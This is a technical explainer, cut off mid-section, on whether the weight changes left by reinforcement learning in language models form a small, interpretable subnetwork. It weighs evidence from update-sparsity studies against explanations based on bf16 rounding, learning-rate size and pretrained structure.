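# Using the weight differences left by reinforcement learning to interpret language models

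## What a weight difference is, and what it would mean to interpret one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes late in training. The model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use RL to make models follow instructions and, more recently, to make them better at mathematics and code.

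Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside such a network. A full model is enormous, and much of what it contains (grammar, geography, the syntax of Python) dates from before RL. Subtracting the weights before RL from the weights after it removes that part and leaves a table of changes, the weight difference, which holds everything that RL did to the model. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights were the same after RL as before, so most of the table is zeros. They also found that separate runs changed overlapping sets of weights. Researchers disagree about what this means. It could give interpretability a smaller object to study, or it could be mostly a by-product of the size of the training steps and the way computers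 store numbers, with little bearing on what the model learned.

### How training moves the weights

Most of the weights are in matrices. A weight matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers $x$, called activations, into another list, $y = Wx$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly input $j$ raises or lowers output $i$. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers, each containing several such matrices. Some belong to the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and the others to the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

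Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to improve the score and how quickly the score would improve. An optimizer, usually Adam, uses the gradient to make a small change to the weights. Later stages update the weights in the same way but score the model differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the open recipe behind the Tülu 3 models. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate about a million example answers token by token. The second stage uses about a million pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts, where a program checks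 whether the model's answer is right.

Not every model goes through pretraining, SFT and RL once each in that order. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, and DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT and RL twice each. A weight difference therefore needs two named checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The earlier one, the starting model, should be the copy from which RL began. Subtracting a pretrained base from a finished chat model would combine the changes made by SFT and RL, which can't be separated using the difference alone.

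SFT and RL differ most in who writes the text. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, put both in one formula. Training tries to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R_\theta(x,y)],$$

the average of a learning signal $R$ over prompts $x$ and responses $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\mu$ for the source of the responses. In SFT the responses come from a fixed stock of demonstrations, and the signal is the log-probability that the model gives them. In on-policy RL the model itself writes the responses with its current weights, and the signal is the reward.

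How a reward changes the weights depends on the algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to a language model, the model samples an answer and a second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. If the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one rises above 1.2 when the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 when it is negative, the gradient for that token drops to zero. These clipping limits come from a setting, here 0.2, that varies between projects. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy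 scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the method scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem, and the two right answers earn a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the weight update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient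 Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and needs no separate reward model. As *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) sets out, the ratio between the model's probability for an answer and a reference model's probability for it stands in for the reward. Training maximizes

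$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the standard form the pairs exist before training starts and the model writes nothing new, so Lambert files DPO under direct alignment and keeps it apart from the policy-gradient algorithms. Mukherjee and colleagues count it as RL. Some of the evidence about "RL" weight differences is therefore evidence about DPO, and there is no guarantee that the two behave alike.

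A KL penalty is a further restraint that developers can add. KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the starting model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Training then maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The $\beta$ in DPO plays the same role. The KL penalty measures change from a fixed model, whereas PPO's clipping compares the model with the slightly older copy that generated the current batch, so small updates can still add up to a large change. Both methods act on the probabilities of text rather than on the weights, so a weight with no influence on those probabilities could move freely under either. According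 to Lambert, many RLVR projects now turn off the KL penalty.

### Few entries or few directions

For each weight matrix, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{RL}} - W_0,$$

the trained matrix minus the starting one, entry by entry. The difference for a whole model is the stack of all these tables. An update mask is the same stack with every changed entry replaced by 1 and every unchanged entry by 0, and the weights under the ones make up the subnetwork. That word is only a label for a set of positions and does not imply that the weights work as a unit. Update sparsity is the unchanged share:

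$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}.$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are all the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and the double bars with the subscript 0 count the nonzero entries. A model can have a sparse difference without being sparse itself, because the unchanged weights are mostly nonzero and still take part in every calculation. A weight that changed during training and then returned to its original value also counts as unchanged.

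The papers use different rules for deciding whether a weight is unchanged. Developers usually store models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant decimal digits. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal if they lie within 0.00001 of each other. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed margin miscounts because the gaps between neighbouring bf16 numbers grow with the size of the number. They use a relative margin of one part in a thousand, which for bf16 amounts to exact equality. Miahi and Belilovsky also require exact equality, but they calculate their headline figure by comparing one training step with the next instead of the start of training with the end. Their percentages of unchanged weights are higher partly because weights have far less time to change in one step than in a full run.

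Sparsity counts entries. Rank is a different measure of smallness: the number of independent directions in which a matrix can move its output. Take two possible differences for a 2-by-2 matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0.02\\0.02&0.04\end{pmatrix}.$$

In $A$, two of the four weights have changed, so its sparsity is 50 percent. But its rank is 2, the highest possible here, so the output can shift in any direction, depending on the input. In $B$, all four weights have changed, so its sparsity is zero. But the second row is twice the first, so its rank is 1. For an input $(x_1,x_2)$, $B$ adds $0.01\,(x_1+2x_2)$ times the vector $(1,2)$ to the output. The shift therefore depends only on $x_1+2x_2$ and always lies along the same line. For an input such as $(2,-1)$, where $x_1+2x_2$ is zero, the layer's output is the same as before RL.

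Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into pieces of this simple kind:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the input, each $u_i$ is a direction in the output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of the link between them. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the $v_i$ as reading information in and the $u_i$ as reading it out. The number $r$ of nonzero singular values is the rank. $B$ has one piece, of strength 0.05. $A$ has two, each of strength 0.01, so dropping either would discard half of the change. At the scale of a real model, a rank-one difference could alter all of the roughly 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, yet two lists of 4,096 numbers would describe it in full.

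Rank in the strict sense also counts weak components as much as strong ones. A difference with singular values 0.05 and 0.00001 has rank 2 but for most purposes behaves as if it had rank 1. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates have almost full rank, but that alone does not rule out that a few strong directions account for most of an update's effect. Some papers also apply SVD to the starting matrix $W_0$, whose strongest singular vectors are its principal directions. A claim that RL avoids principal directions is about $W_0$, so it can be true of a model whose update $\Delta W$ is nearly rank-one.

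### Four claims about the changed weights

Interpreting a weight difference means stating what the model computes after RL that it did not compute before, in terms that a person can check and precisely enough to predict what the model will do with new text. We cannot interpret a single entry on its own. For example, to understand a change of 0.01 in row 812, column 3,011, we need to know what activation 3,011 represents, which depends partly on the unchanged weights in earlier layers.

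Researchers have mostly looked for meaning in the activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for some property of the input or output, such as "this text is French". A neuron is a single coordinate of the activations inside the feed-forward part, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. In superposition, the activations represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A simple example is three features represented by arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane.

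The claim that *few weights changed* rests on a count. It would give an interpretability researcher fewer weights to examine and an easy way to rule out components. If every weight in a component stayed the same, RL did not directly change that component, though its inputs may have changed. The remaining list would still be too long for anyone to read. In one Llama model of eight billion weights, Mukherjee and colleagues counted 81.4 percent as unchanged after DPO, which leaves about 1.5 billion that changed.

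If the same weights change in every run, a researcher could map them once and reuse the map for the next run, or monitor those weights during training. But two runs can change exactly the same weights in opposite directions, with one adding 0.01 wherever the other subtracts it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, so the direction of one gives almost no information about the direction of the other. Even if a weight changes in every run, the model may not need that change to learn the task. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports training 20 small models for each task, each free to change only a random 1 percent of its weights. Nearly all of them did as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, although their sets of trainable weights hardly overlapped.

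Researchers can establish that those weights cause the new behaviour only by intervening on them. A graft copies selected changed weights from the trained model into the starting model, to see whether the behaviour appears. A reversion resets selected weights in the trained model to their old values, to see whether the behaviour disappears. Grafting every changed weight rebuilds the trained model, because by definition nothing else differs, so the complete subnetwork passes the test automatically. The experiment becomes informative when it moves only part of the subnetwork, compares the result with a random part of the same size, and checks which behaviours transfer. If this succeeded, researchers could locate and undo an unwanted behaviour from RL, even without understanding how it worked.

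A weight difference would be readable in the ordinary sense only if a group of its weights stood for one concept. A researcher could then label the group and use the label to predict when it matters. Causal evidence does not establish this. Resetting a group of weights might ruin a model's mathematics because the group carries the format of the answer, the habit of writing out long solutions, or parts of both and something unrelated. For the label to be justified, the group would have to affect the model where the concept is present and have no effect elsewhere.

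### Three views of the pattern

The most literal reading treats the changed weights as a meaningful subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained starting models, updating only this subnetwork, and got nearly the same final weights as in the full run. They take this result and the overlap between runs as a sign that the pretrained model contains a structure that RL at least partly reuses from run to run.

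Other researchers attribute the pattern mostly to rounding, step size and pretrained structure. Miahi and Belilovsky find that almost every weight receives a nonzero gradient at every step, but that most of the resulting changes are so small that rounding to bf16 erases them. Zhu and colleagues add that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the larger changes into the same regions regardless of the training data, and they call the sparsity itself a superficial artifact of that bias.

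The remaining view is that the change is compact in directions rather than in single weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest SVD component of each matrix's difference, scaled it up to the size of the full difference, and report recovering about 99 percent of the trained models' reasoning performance. If directions are the right unit, a mask of changed entries describes the difference in the wrong coordinates. A single difference could fit more than one of these descriptions, since rounding a small rank-one update to bf16 would leave scattered nonzero entries and, very probably, a high rank.

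## The case that reinforcement learning changes a small, identifiable subnetwork

The best evidence for a meaningful subnetwork began with a comparison of published models, which required no new training. Developers often publish a model's weights from before and after RL on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten such pairs and counted the weights that were unchanged to within their margin of 0.00001. They did the same for three models before and after SFT. RL left at least 68.5 percent of the weights unchanged in every pair, while SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

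| Trained model | Method | Does the model write its own answers during training? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | No | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | No | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | No | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | No | 81.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | No | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | No | 76.9% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Yes | 86.0% |
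| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | Yes | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | Yes | 77.0% |

KTO, SimPO and ORPO are relatives of DPO that learn from a fixed set of answers. PRIME is an online algorithm that also rewards the intermediate steps of a solution. So in six of the ten rows, the model generated no answers during training. But the other four rows range from 68.5 to 86 percent, so the pattern does not depend on counting DPO as RL.

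Mukherjee and colleagues say in their abstract that RL changes 5 to 30 percent of the weights, but their appendix includes a second Mistral model, trained with ORPO, in which almost 47 percent changed. Their main table also gives 86.5 percent for a Llama model trained with SimPO, while the appendix gives 76.4 percent for that model and assigns the 86.5 percent to a different Llama model. Even with these discrepancies, RL changed fewer weights than SFT.

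Two results suggest that most of these models' weights would stay unchanged even with more RL. Mukherjee and colleagues checked 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run and found that the unchanged share fell at first, then levelled off at around 80 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many as the PRIME model, and RL left 86 percent of its weights unchanged. The researchers concede that every model in the study could be badly undertrained but think this unlikely. However, R1-Zero is only one model, and its developers chose its training settings for other reasons, so its result doesn't show how the share of changed weights would grow with longer training of the same model.

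The changed weights are spread fairly evenly across nearly every matrix in every layer. The exception is the layer normalization weights, which rescale the activations between the larger matrices and hardly change. *Sparsity Curse* reports a less even distribution in its own set of open models, with most of the updates in the middle layers. In either case, a researcher could not set aside most of the network and study one block.

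The updates also have nearly full rank. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank of a matrix's update was between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. They conclude that RL picks out a small set of weights that can still move a layer's output in almost any direction. The high rank does rule out an update that lies strictly within a few directions, but very few changed entries are needed to reach full rank. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 4,096 changed entries (about 0.02 percent of the matrix) are enough if there is one in each row and each column. With millions of scattered changes, one would expect nearly full rank even if the positions were random.

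### Retraining only the changed weights

The subtraction shows which weights ended up where they started. Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to establish the stronger claim that training never needed to update those weights.

They first trained a model with RL in the usual way and made a mask with a one for each weight that changed and a zero for each that didn't. Then they retrained the starting model with the same data, settings and number of steps. At each step they calculated the gradient for all the weights but set it to zero wherever the mask had a zero, so only the weights that changed in the first run could change in the second. Finally, they compared the two finished models' answers to test questions and their individual weights.

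Two experiments, one with DPO and one with PRIME, compared a model trained with most of its weights frozen to a model from an ordinary run. With DPO, the frozen model averaged 41.9 percent on five sets of reasoning and science questions, against 40.3 percent for the ordinary model. With PRIME, the frozen model solved 72.2 percent of a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8 percent, and 45.5 percent of the hardest ones, against 40.3 percent. The frozen model did at least as well on every test, and in the DPO experiment its training loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) was also consistently lower.

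The 2.4-point improvement is too small to read much into. It amounts to 12 of the 500 problems, and the sampling error on a score near 70 percent is about 2 points. The safer reading is that freezing did no visible harm. However, Mukherjee and colleagues do not give the starting models' scores in this comparison, so it is hard to know how much improvement there was for the frozen run to recover.

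The agreement between the weights is more unusual. Earlier work on the "lottery ticket hypothesis" had found small subnetworks that could match a full network's accuracy when trained alone. Here the second run also produced nearly the same weights. Within a margin of 0.00001, the two DPO models agreed on 94.0 percent of their weights and the two PRIME models on 90.5 percent.

Most of that agreement is automatic, because the weights outside the mask stayed at their starting values in the second run and ended within the margin of those values in the first. If the DPO run left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged, as in the public model, the other 12.6 points of agreement would come from the 18.6 percent of weights that were free to move. About two-thirds of those weights would then have agreed between the two runs. For PRIME, the same calculation with the public model's 77 percent gives about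 59 percent. These rates are still high for two training runs, but they are well below the 94 and 90.5 percent for all weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues add that the two models are 100 percent identical with a margin of 0.0001, which is ten times looser. To judge this figure, we need to know how many weights differ between the *starting* model and the trained model at the same margin. If hardly any do, then a model that had received no RL would also pass as nearly identical. The appendix doesn't give that number, because its loosest margin is 0.00001, but it does show that the choice of margin can make a large difference. For the Eurus model trained with KTO, loosening the margin from 0.000001 to 0.00001 raised the share of weights counted as unchanged from 73.1 to 96.0 percent.

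The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, lets us roughly estimate how far the weights moved. It peaked at 0.0000005 in both experiments. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so a weight would need around 200 steps in the same direction, all at the peak rate, to move 0.0001. Some weights probably moved that far, but most probably did not. Weights between about 0.016 and 0.031 give the claim some support. Neighbouring bf16 values in that range are 0.00012 apart, so any disagreement between the two runs would exceed the 0.0001 margin, which means the runs must have agreed exactly on those weights. But a weight that large has to move about 0.00006 before its stored value changes, and many of them may have agreed because neither run moved them far enough.

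### Training on familiar text

Mukherjee and colleagues think the sparsity comes mainly from the text the model trains on. In online RL, the model trains on its own answers, which it already gives a fairly high probability, so small changes should be enough to make the good ones more likely. The demonstrations in ordinary SFT may be unlike anything the model would write. Methods such as DPO can train on either kind of text, depending on whether the model has already had SFT on similar data.

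If this is right, SFT on the model's own answers should also produce sparse updates. They tested this with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a filter keeps the good ones and the model trains to imitate them. This left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figure was 69.4 percent in a public model trained with RAFT++, which repeats the sampling as the model improves. DPO on unfamiliar data should produce dense updates, and in their example, Zephyr-7B-beta, only about 7 percent of the weights were unchanged.

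A GRPO run with a KL penalty, which developers use to keep a model close to its starting point, left 69.8 percent of the weights unchanged. A run without one left 68.8 percent unchanged, so the penalty can't be the main reason that most weights stay the same. A round of SFT before RL can't be the main reason either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none.

The rejection-sampling result is the most persuasive of these because it separates the source of the text from the learning method. The Zephyr comparison is weaker because it uses a finished public model, which differs from the others in its data and training settings as well as in how familiar the data was. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes had to rely on public checkpoints and that several causes may interact. They did not investigate the learning rate, so it remains unclear whether familiar text or small update steps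 were the main reason so few weights changed.

Their explanation also makes the pattern less specific to RL than the title of their paper suggests. SFT can produce a sparse weight difference, and DPO can produce a dense one. A sparse difference therefore does not show that the model acquired something peculiar to RL, such as a habit of pursuing reward. Familiar text also explains only why few weights change, not why those particular weights do. The argument that RL targets particular weights depends on the overlap between runs. About 60 percent of the weights that changed with one random seed also changed with another, compared with about 37 percent expected by chance.

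### From a subnetwork to a circuit

Mukherjee and colleagues mostly draw practical conclusions. Developers might save computing power by training only the subnetwork, or by finding it with an algorithm that needs less compute, such as DPO, and then reusing part of it in one that needs more. They also suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. These ideas don't depend on the changed weights being interpretable.

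*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) comes closer to an argument about interpretability. It suggests that RL from human feedback "might naturally home in on such critical circuits", where a circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. It also compares the changed weights to knobs that RL reliably turns.

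The argument would be that RL gave the model a new behaviour and changed only the subnetwork, so the subnetwork must contain whatever is new. Training the subnetwork alone produces the same model, so the other changes were unnecessary. Different runs find overlapping subnetworks, so the pretrained model probably contained the relevant circuit already. If the argument holds, an interpretability researcher could study only the subnetwork.

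Balashov's preprint shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the earlier results, because its retraining scores match those of Mukherjee and colleagues more exactly than two separate sets of training runs would be likely to. The scores are the same to the decimal on four of the DPO tests and at every difficulty level of the mathematics problems. The DPO averages, 40.3 and 41.9, are also the same, and they are only correct if they include a fifth test that is missing from Balashov's table.

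The basic count has independent support. *Sparsity Curse* measured other open models and also found that RL changed fewer weights than SFT. Zhu and colleagues used a different rule for what counts as a change and found that the changed weights in five models trained from the same starting point overlapped more than chance would predict. But *Sparsity Curse* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about circuits from Balashov's. Because the updates of different RL models point in unrelated directions, it proposes that each run strengthens a different "circuit shortcut" for the same task. If so, there would be no single circuit for researchers to map once and reuse.

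Studying only the weights that changed in the smaller Tulu model would reduce the number to examine from eight billion to about 1.5 billion, a factor of about 5.4. A person looking at one weight per second without stopping would still need 47 years to examine them all. Higher sparsity does not necessarily mean fewer changed weights, because the models with higher sparsity tend to be larger. In the 70-billion-weight Tulu model, 95.2 percent of the weights did not change, but that leaves about 3.4 billion that did, more than twice as many as in the smaller model.

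The spread of the changes also makes a small subnetwork harder to identify. If RL changes 18.6 percent of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the changes are spread fairly evenly, each row contains about 760 of them. Each row calculates one output, so RL has directly altered practically every output of the matrix, even though about four-fifths of the entries are unchanged. Researchers usually study neurons, attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) or directions in the activations, and at that level there may be no component they can exclude.

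Most of these billion or so weights could be irrelevant to the new behaviour. If only a few thousand were responsible for it, the subnetwork would be a useful place to start looking for them. The retraining experiment doesn't test this, because it freezes only the weights outside the subnetwork and never removes any of the changed ones. It shows that the frozen weights did not need to change, which does not make them irrelevant to the behaviour. A changed weight in a late layer may have its effect only because an unchanged weight in an early layer helps produce the right input.

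The two models could also match closely without the subnetwork working as a unit. Both runs began from the same weights and used the same data. In the first run, the weights outside the mask ended almost exactly where they began, and most of them probably never moved far. Freezing them in the second run would then make little difference to the model at any point in training, so the gradients for the remaining weights would be similar in both runs, pushing them to similar values. This would happen whether the remaining weights formed one circuit, a thousand unrelated ones, or one circuit plus many changes that did nothing.

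Mukherjee and colleagues could have tested whether their subnetwork was special by retraining a random set of weights of the same size. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* reports a similar test, in which training a random 1 percent of the weights worked about as well as full training and better than training only the first or last layer. Performance held up in most cases with a random 0.05 percent and collapsed at around 0.01 percent. So a set of weights may be sufficient for learning a task without having any special connection with it.

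The comparison isn't exact, because the random sets needed a learning rate 100 times higher than ordinary training, so each weight could move much further, and their runs broke down more often. The largest model also had only 1.5 billion weights. The overlap between seeds suggests that ordinary RL, with its small steps, favours particular weights, but the model might still be able to learn the same thing by changing others. To find out which of the changed weights the finished model relies on, researchers have to graft or revert some of them and measure the effect on its behaviour.

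## The case that the pattern comes from rounding, step size and pretrained structure

A weight can look unchanged after RL because training never moved it, or because training moved it by less than the storage format can record. Movements too small to record seem to account for most of the zeros in a typical weight difference. If so, whether a weight appears in the update mask depends heavily on how large it was before RL and how big the training steps were, and the mask may mostly reflect the pretrained model rather than the task.

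### How rounding hides a change

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its fraction. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. The computer stores a more precise weight in bf16 by rounding it to the nearest available value, so the stored weight stays the same until the precise one passes the midpoint between two neighbouring values.

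Suppose the learning rate is 0.000003 and a weight starts at 1/64 (about 0.0156). The next bf16 value above it is 0.00012 away, so the weight has to rise by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At roughly one learning rate per step, that takes about twenty steps in the same direction. For a weight of 0.0005, the neighbouring values are less than 0.000004 away, so it has to move less than 0.000002, and one step can be enough. If training pushed both weights upward for five steps, a mask of changed weights would include only the smaller one, although both had moved the same distance.

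Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, at this learning rate, a single step will usually change the stored values only of weights smaller than about 0.00077 in magnitude. In the five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they measured, between 94.8 and 97.6 percent of the weights were larger than that. So one can predict, without knowing anything about the task, that about 95 percent or more of the stored weights will stay the same in any one step.

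Training software usually keeps a second copy of the model in 32-bit precision, where neighbouring values are 65,536 times closer together than in bf16. The optimizer updates this copy, called the master weights, and the computer rounds it to bf16 whenever the model runs. Small steps add up in the master weights until the rounded value changes. Some runs have no master weights and update the bf16 values directly, so any step too small to change a value is lost. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), such runs need a higher learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

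### Dense gradients and small steps

Miahi and Belilovsky trained their five models with GRPO on mathematics problems for 400 steps. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the stored values did not change.

A larger gradient does little to get a weight past the rounding threshold, because Adam rescales it. The change in a weight at each step is

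$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were a thousand times larger, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow about a thousandfold and the step would stay the same size. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step can't exceed ten times the learning rate under Adam's default settings, or about 1.4 times under the settings that many language model developers use. They expect a typical step to be close to the learning rate itself, although they have yet to measure this during training.

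That leaves the learning rate as the main control on how many stored weights change. This can be checked in the first 20 steps of the runs, when the learning rate climbed from zero to its full value. Almost no stored weights changed at the start. The unchanged share fell to about 98 percent as the learning rate reached its peak, then settled at 99 to 99.5 percent. Developers have little room to raise the rate, since training became unstable above about 0.000005. RL therefore runs at learning rates too low for most single-step updates to show up in the stored weights, and this has nothing to do with which weights matter.

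*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the master and bf16 copies of the weights in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. In five RL setups, each update changed between 99.4 and 99.7 percent of the 32-bit master weights but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the bf16 weights. In a GRPO run, about 2.4 percent of the weights changed in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing than bf16, and 0.07 percent changed in FP8, an 8-bit format with coarser spacing. The subnetwork is thus 37 times larger in FP16 than in FP8, and in 32 bits it includes nearly the whole model, even though the format chosen for the count has no bearing on what the model learned.

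The 32-bit count is also a poor measure of learning. Adam can give a weight with a small gradient as large a step as one with a large gradient, so almost every master weight moves whether or not it matters to the task. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports RL experiments that instead use plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so weights with small gradients barely move. In an eight-billion-weight Qwen model, a common version of Adam changed about 10 percent of the weights, while SGD changed about 0.01 percent and still produced competitive results.

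That leaves roughly 800,000 changed weights instead of 800 million. Under SGD, the gradients, and therefore the task, should also have more influence on which weights change. If so, a researcher who wants a small and meaningful subnetwork might do better to train a model with SGD than to study public models trained with Adam.

Small updates can make the weight changes from SFT sparse as well. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports high update sparsity in robot-control models trained with a form of SFT that limits how far the model can move. Mukherjee and colleagues also found high sparsity after SFT on a model's own answers.

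### Training in 32 bits throughout

The most direct test is to train without bf16. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* while testing whether sparse updates explain why RL makes models forget less than SFT does. When they repeated the same training in 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the weight differences were no longer sparse.

The paper's main text gives this result in one sentence, without scores or percentages, so it is hard to judge how close the match was. But the result agrees with the direct counts by Hu and colleagues, and it is evidence against the idea that most weights stay the same because the task requires only a few to change.

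This doesn't show that the changes hidden by rounding matter. The bf16 models did just as well without them. In a model that runs in bf16, a change that disappears in rounding can't affect any answer, so the mask still covers every weight change behind the new behaviour. Rounding does undermine the inference from "this weight changed" to "RL needed this weight".

### Counting over a whole run

More of the stored values should change over a full run than in a single step, because small steps accumulate in the master weights. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart, the unchanged share was slightly lower but still above 97 percent. *Sparsity Curse* also reports that the unchanged share fell gradually during PPO training.

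Zhu and colleagues used their relative margin to compare public models before and after training. RL left 36.3 to 91.7 percent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent. The table shows 11 of their 15 comparisons.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | Mixed | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | Mathematics | 53.8% |
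| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Archer-Code | GRPO | Code | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepCoder | GRPO | Code | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL | GRPO | Mixed | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | ProRL v2 | Reinforce++ | Mixed | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Klear-Reasoner SFT | SFT | Mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner SFT | Klear-Reasoner | GRPO | Mathematics and code | 69.5% |
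| Qwen3 14B | UniReason SFT | SFT | Mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | UniReason RL | GRPO | Mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | UloRL | GRPO | Mathematics | 91.7% |

The two 14-billion-weight models are the best comparison. Both began from the same weights, trained on mathematics and reached similar mathematics scores, yet SFT changed about 81 percent of the weights and RL about 32 percent. The methods therefore still differ under a stricter count. But in the five RL models that began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, RL changed between 46 and 64 percent of the weights, which is hard to describe as a small subnetwork. RL changed the largest share of weights in the two ProRL models, from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps, as one would expect if small steps accumulate.

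Some of the gap between these figures and those of Mukherjee and colleagues probably comes from the counting method. Theirs counts a weight as changed only if it differs by more than 0.00001. This never counts an unchanged bf16 weight as changed, but it can miss real changes in the weights that change most easily, those with magnitudes below about 0.002, because neighbouring bf16 values there are closer together than 0.00001.

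### Why rounding alone may not be enough

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding hides small changes. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. But they argue that rounding alone can't determine where the visible changes occur, because the training software they used accumulates updates in 32 bits. If RL keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, its stored value will eventually change, even if the weight is large.

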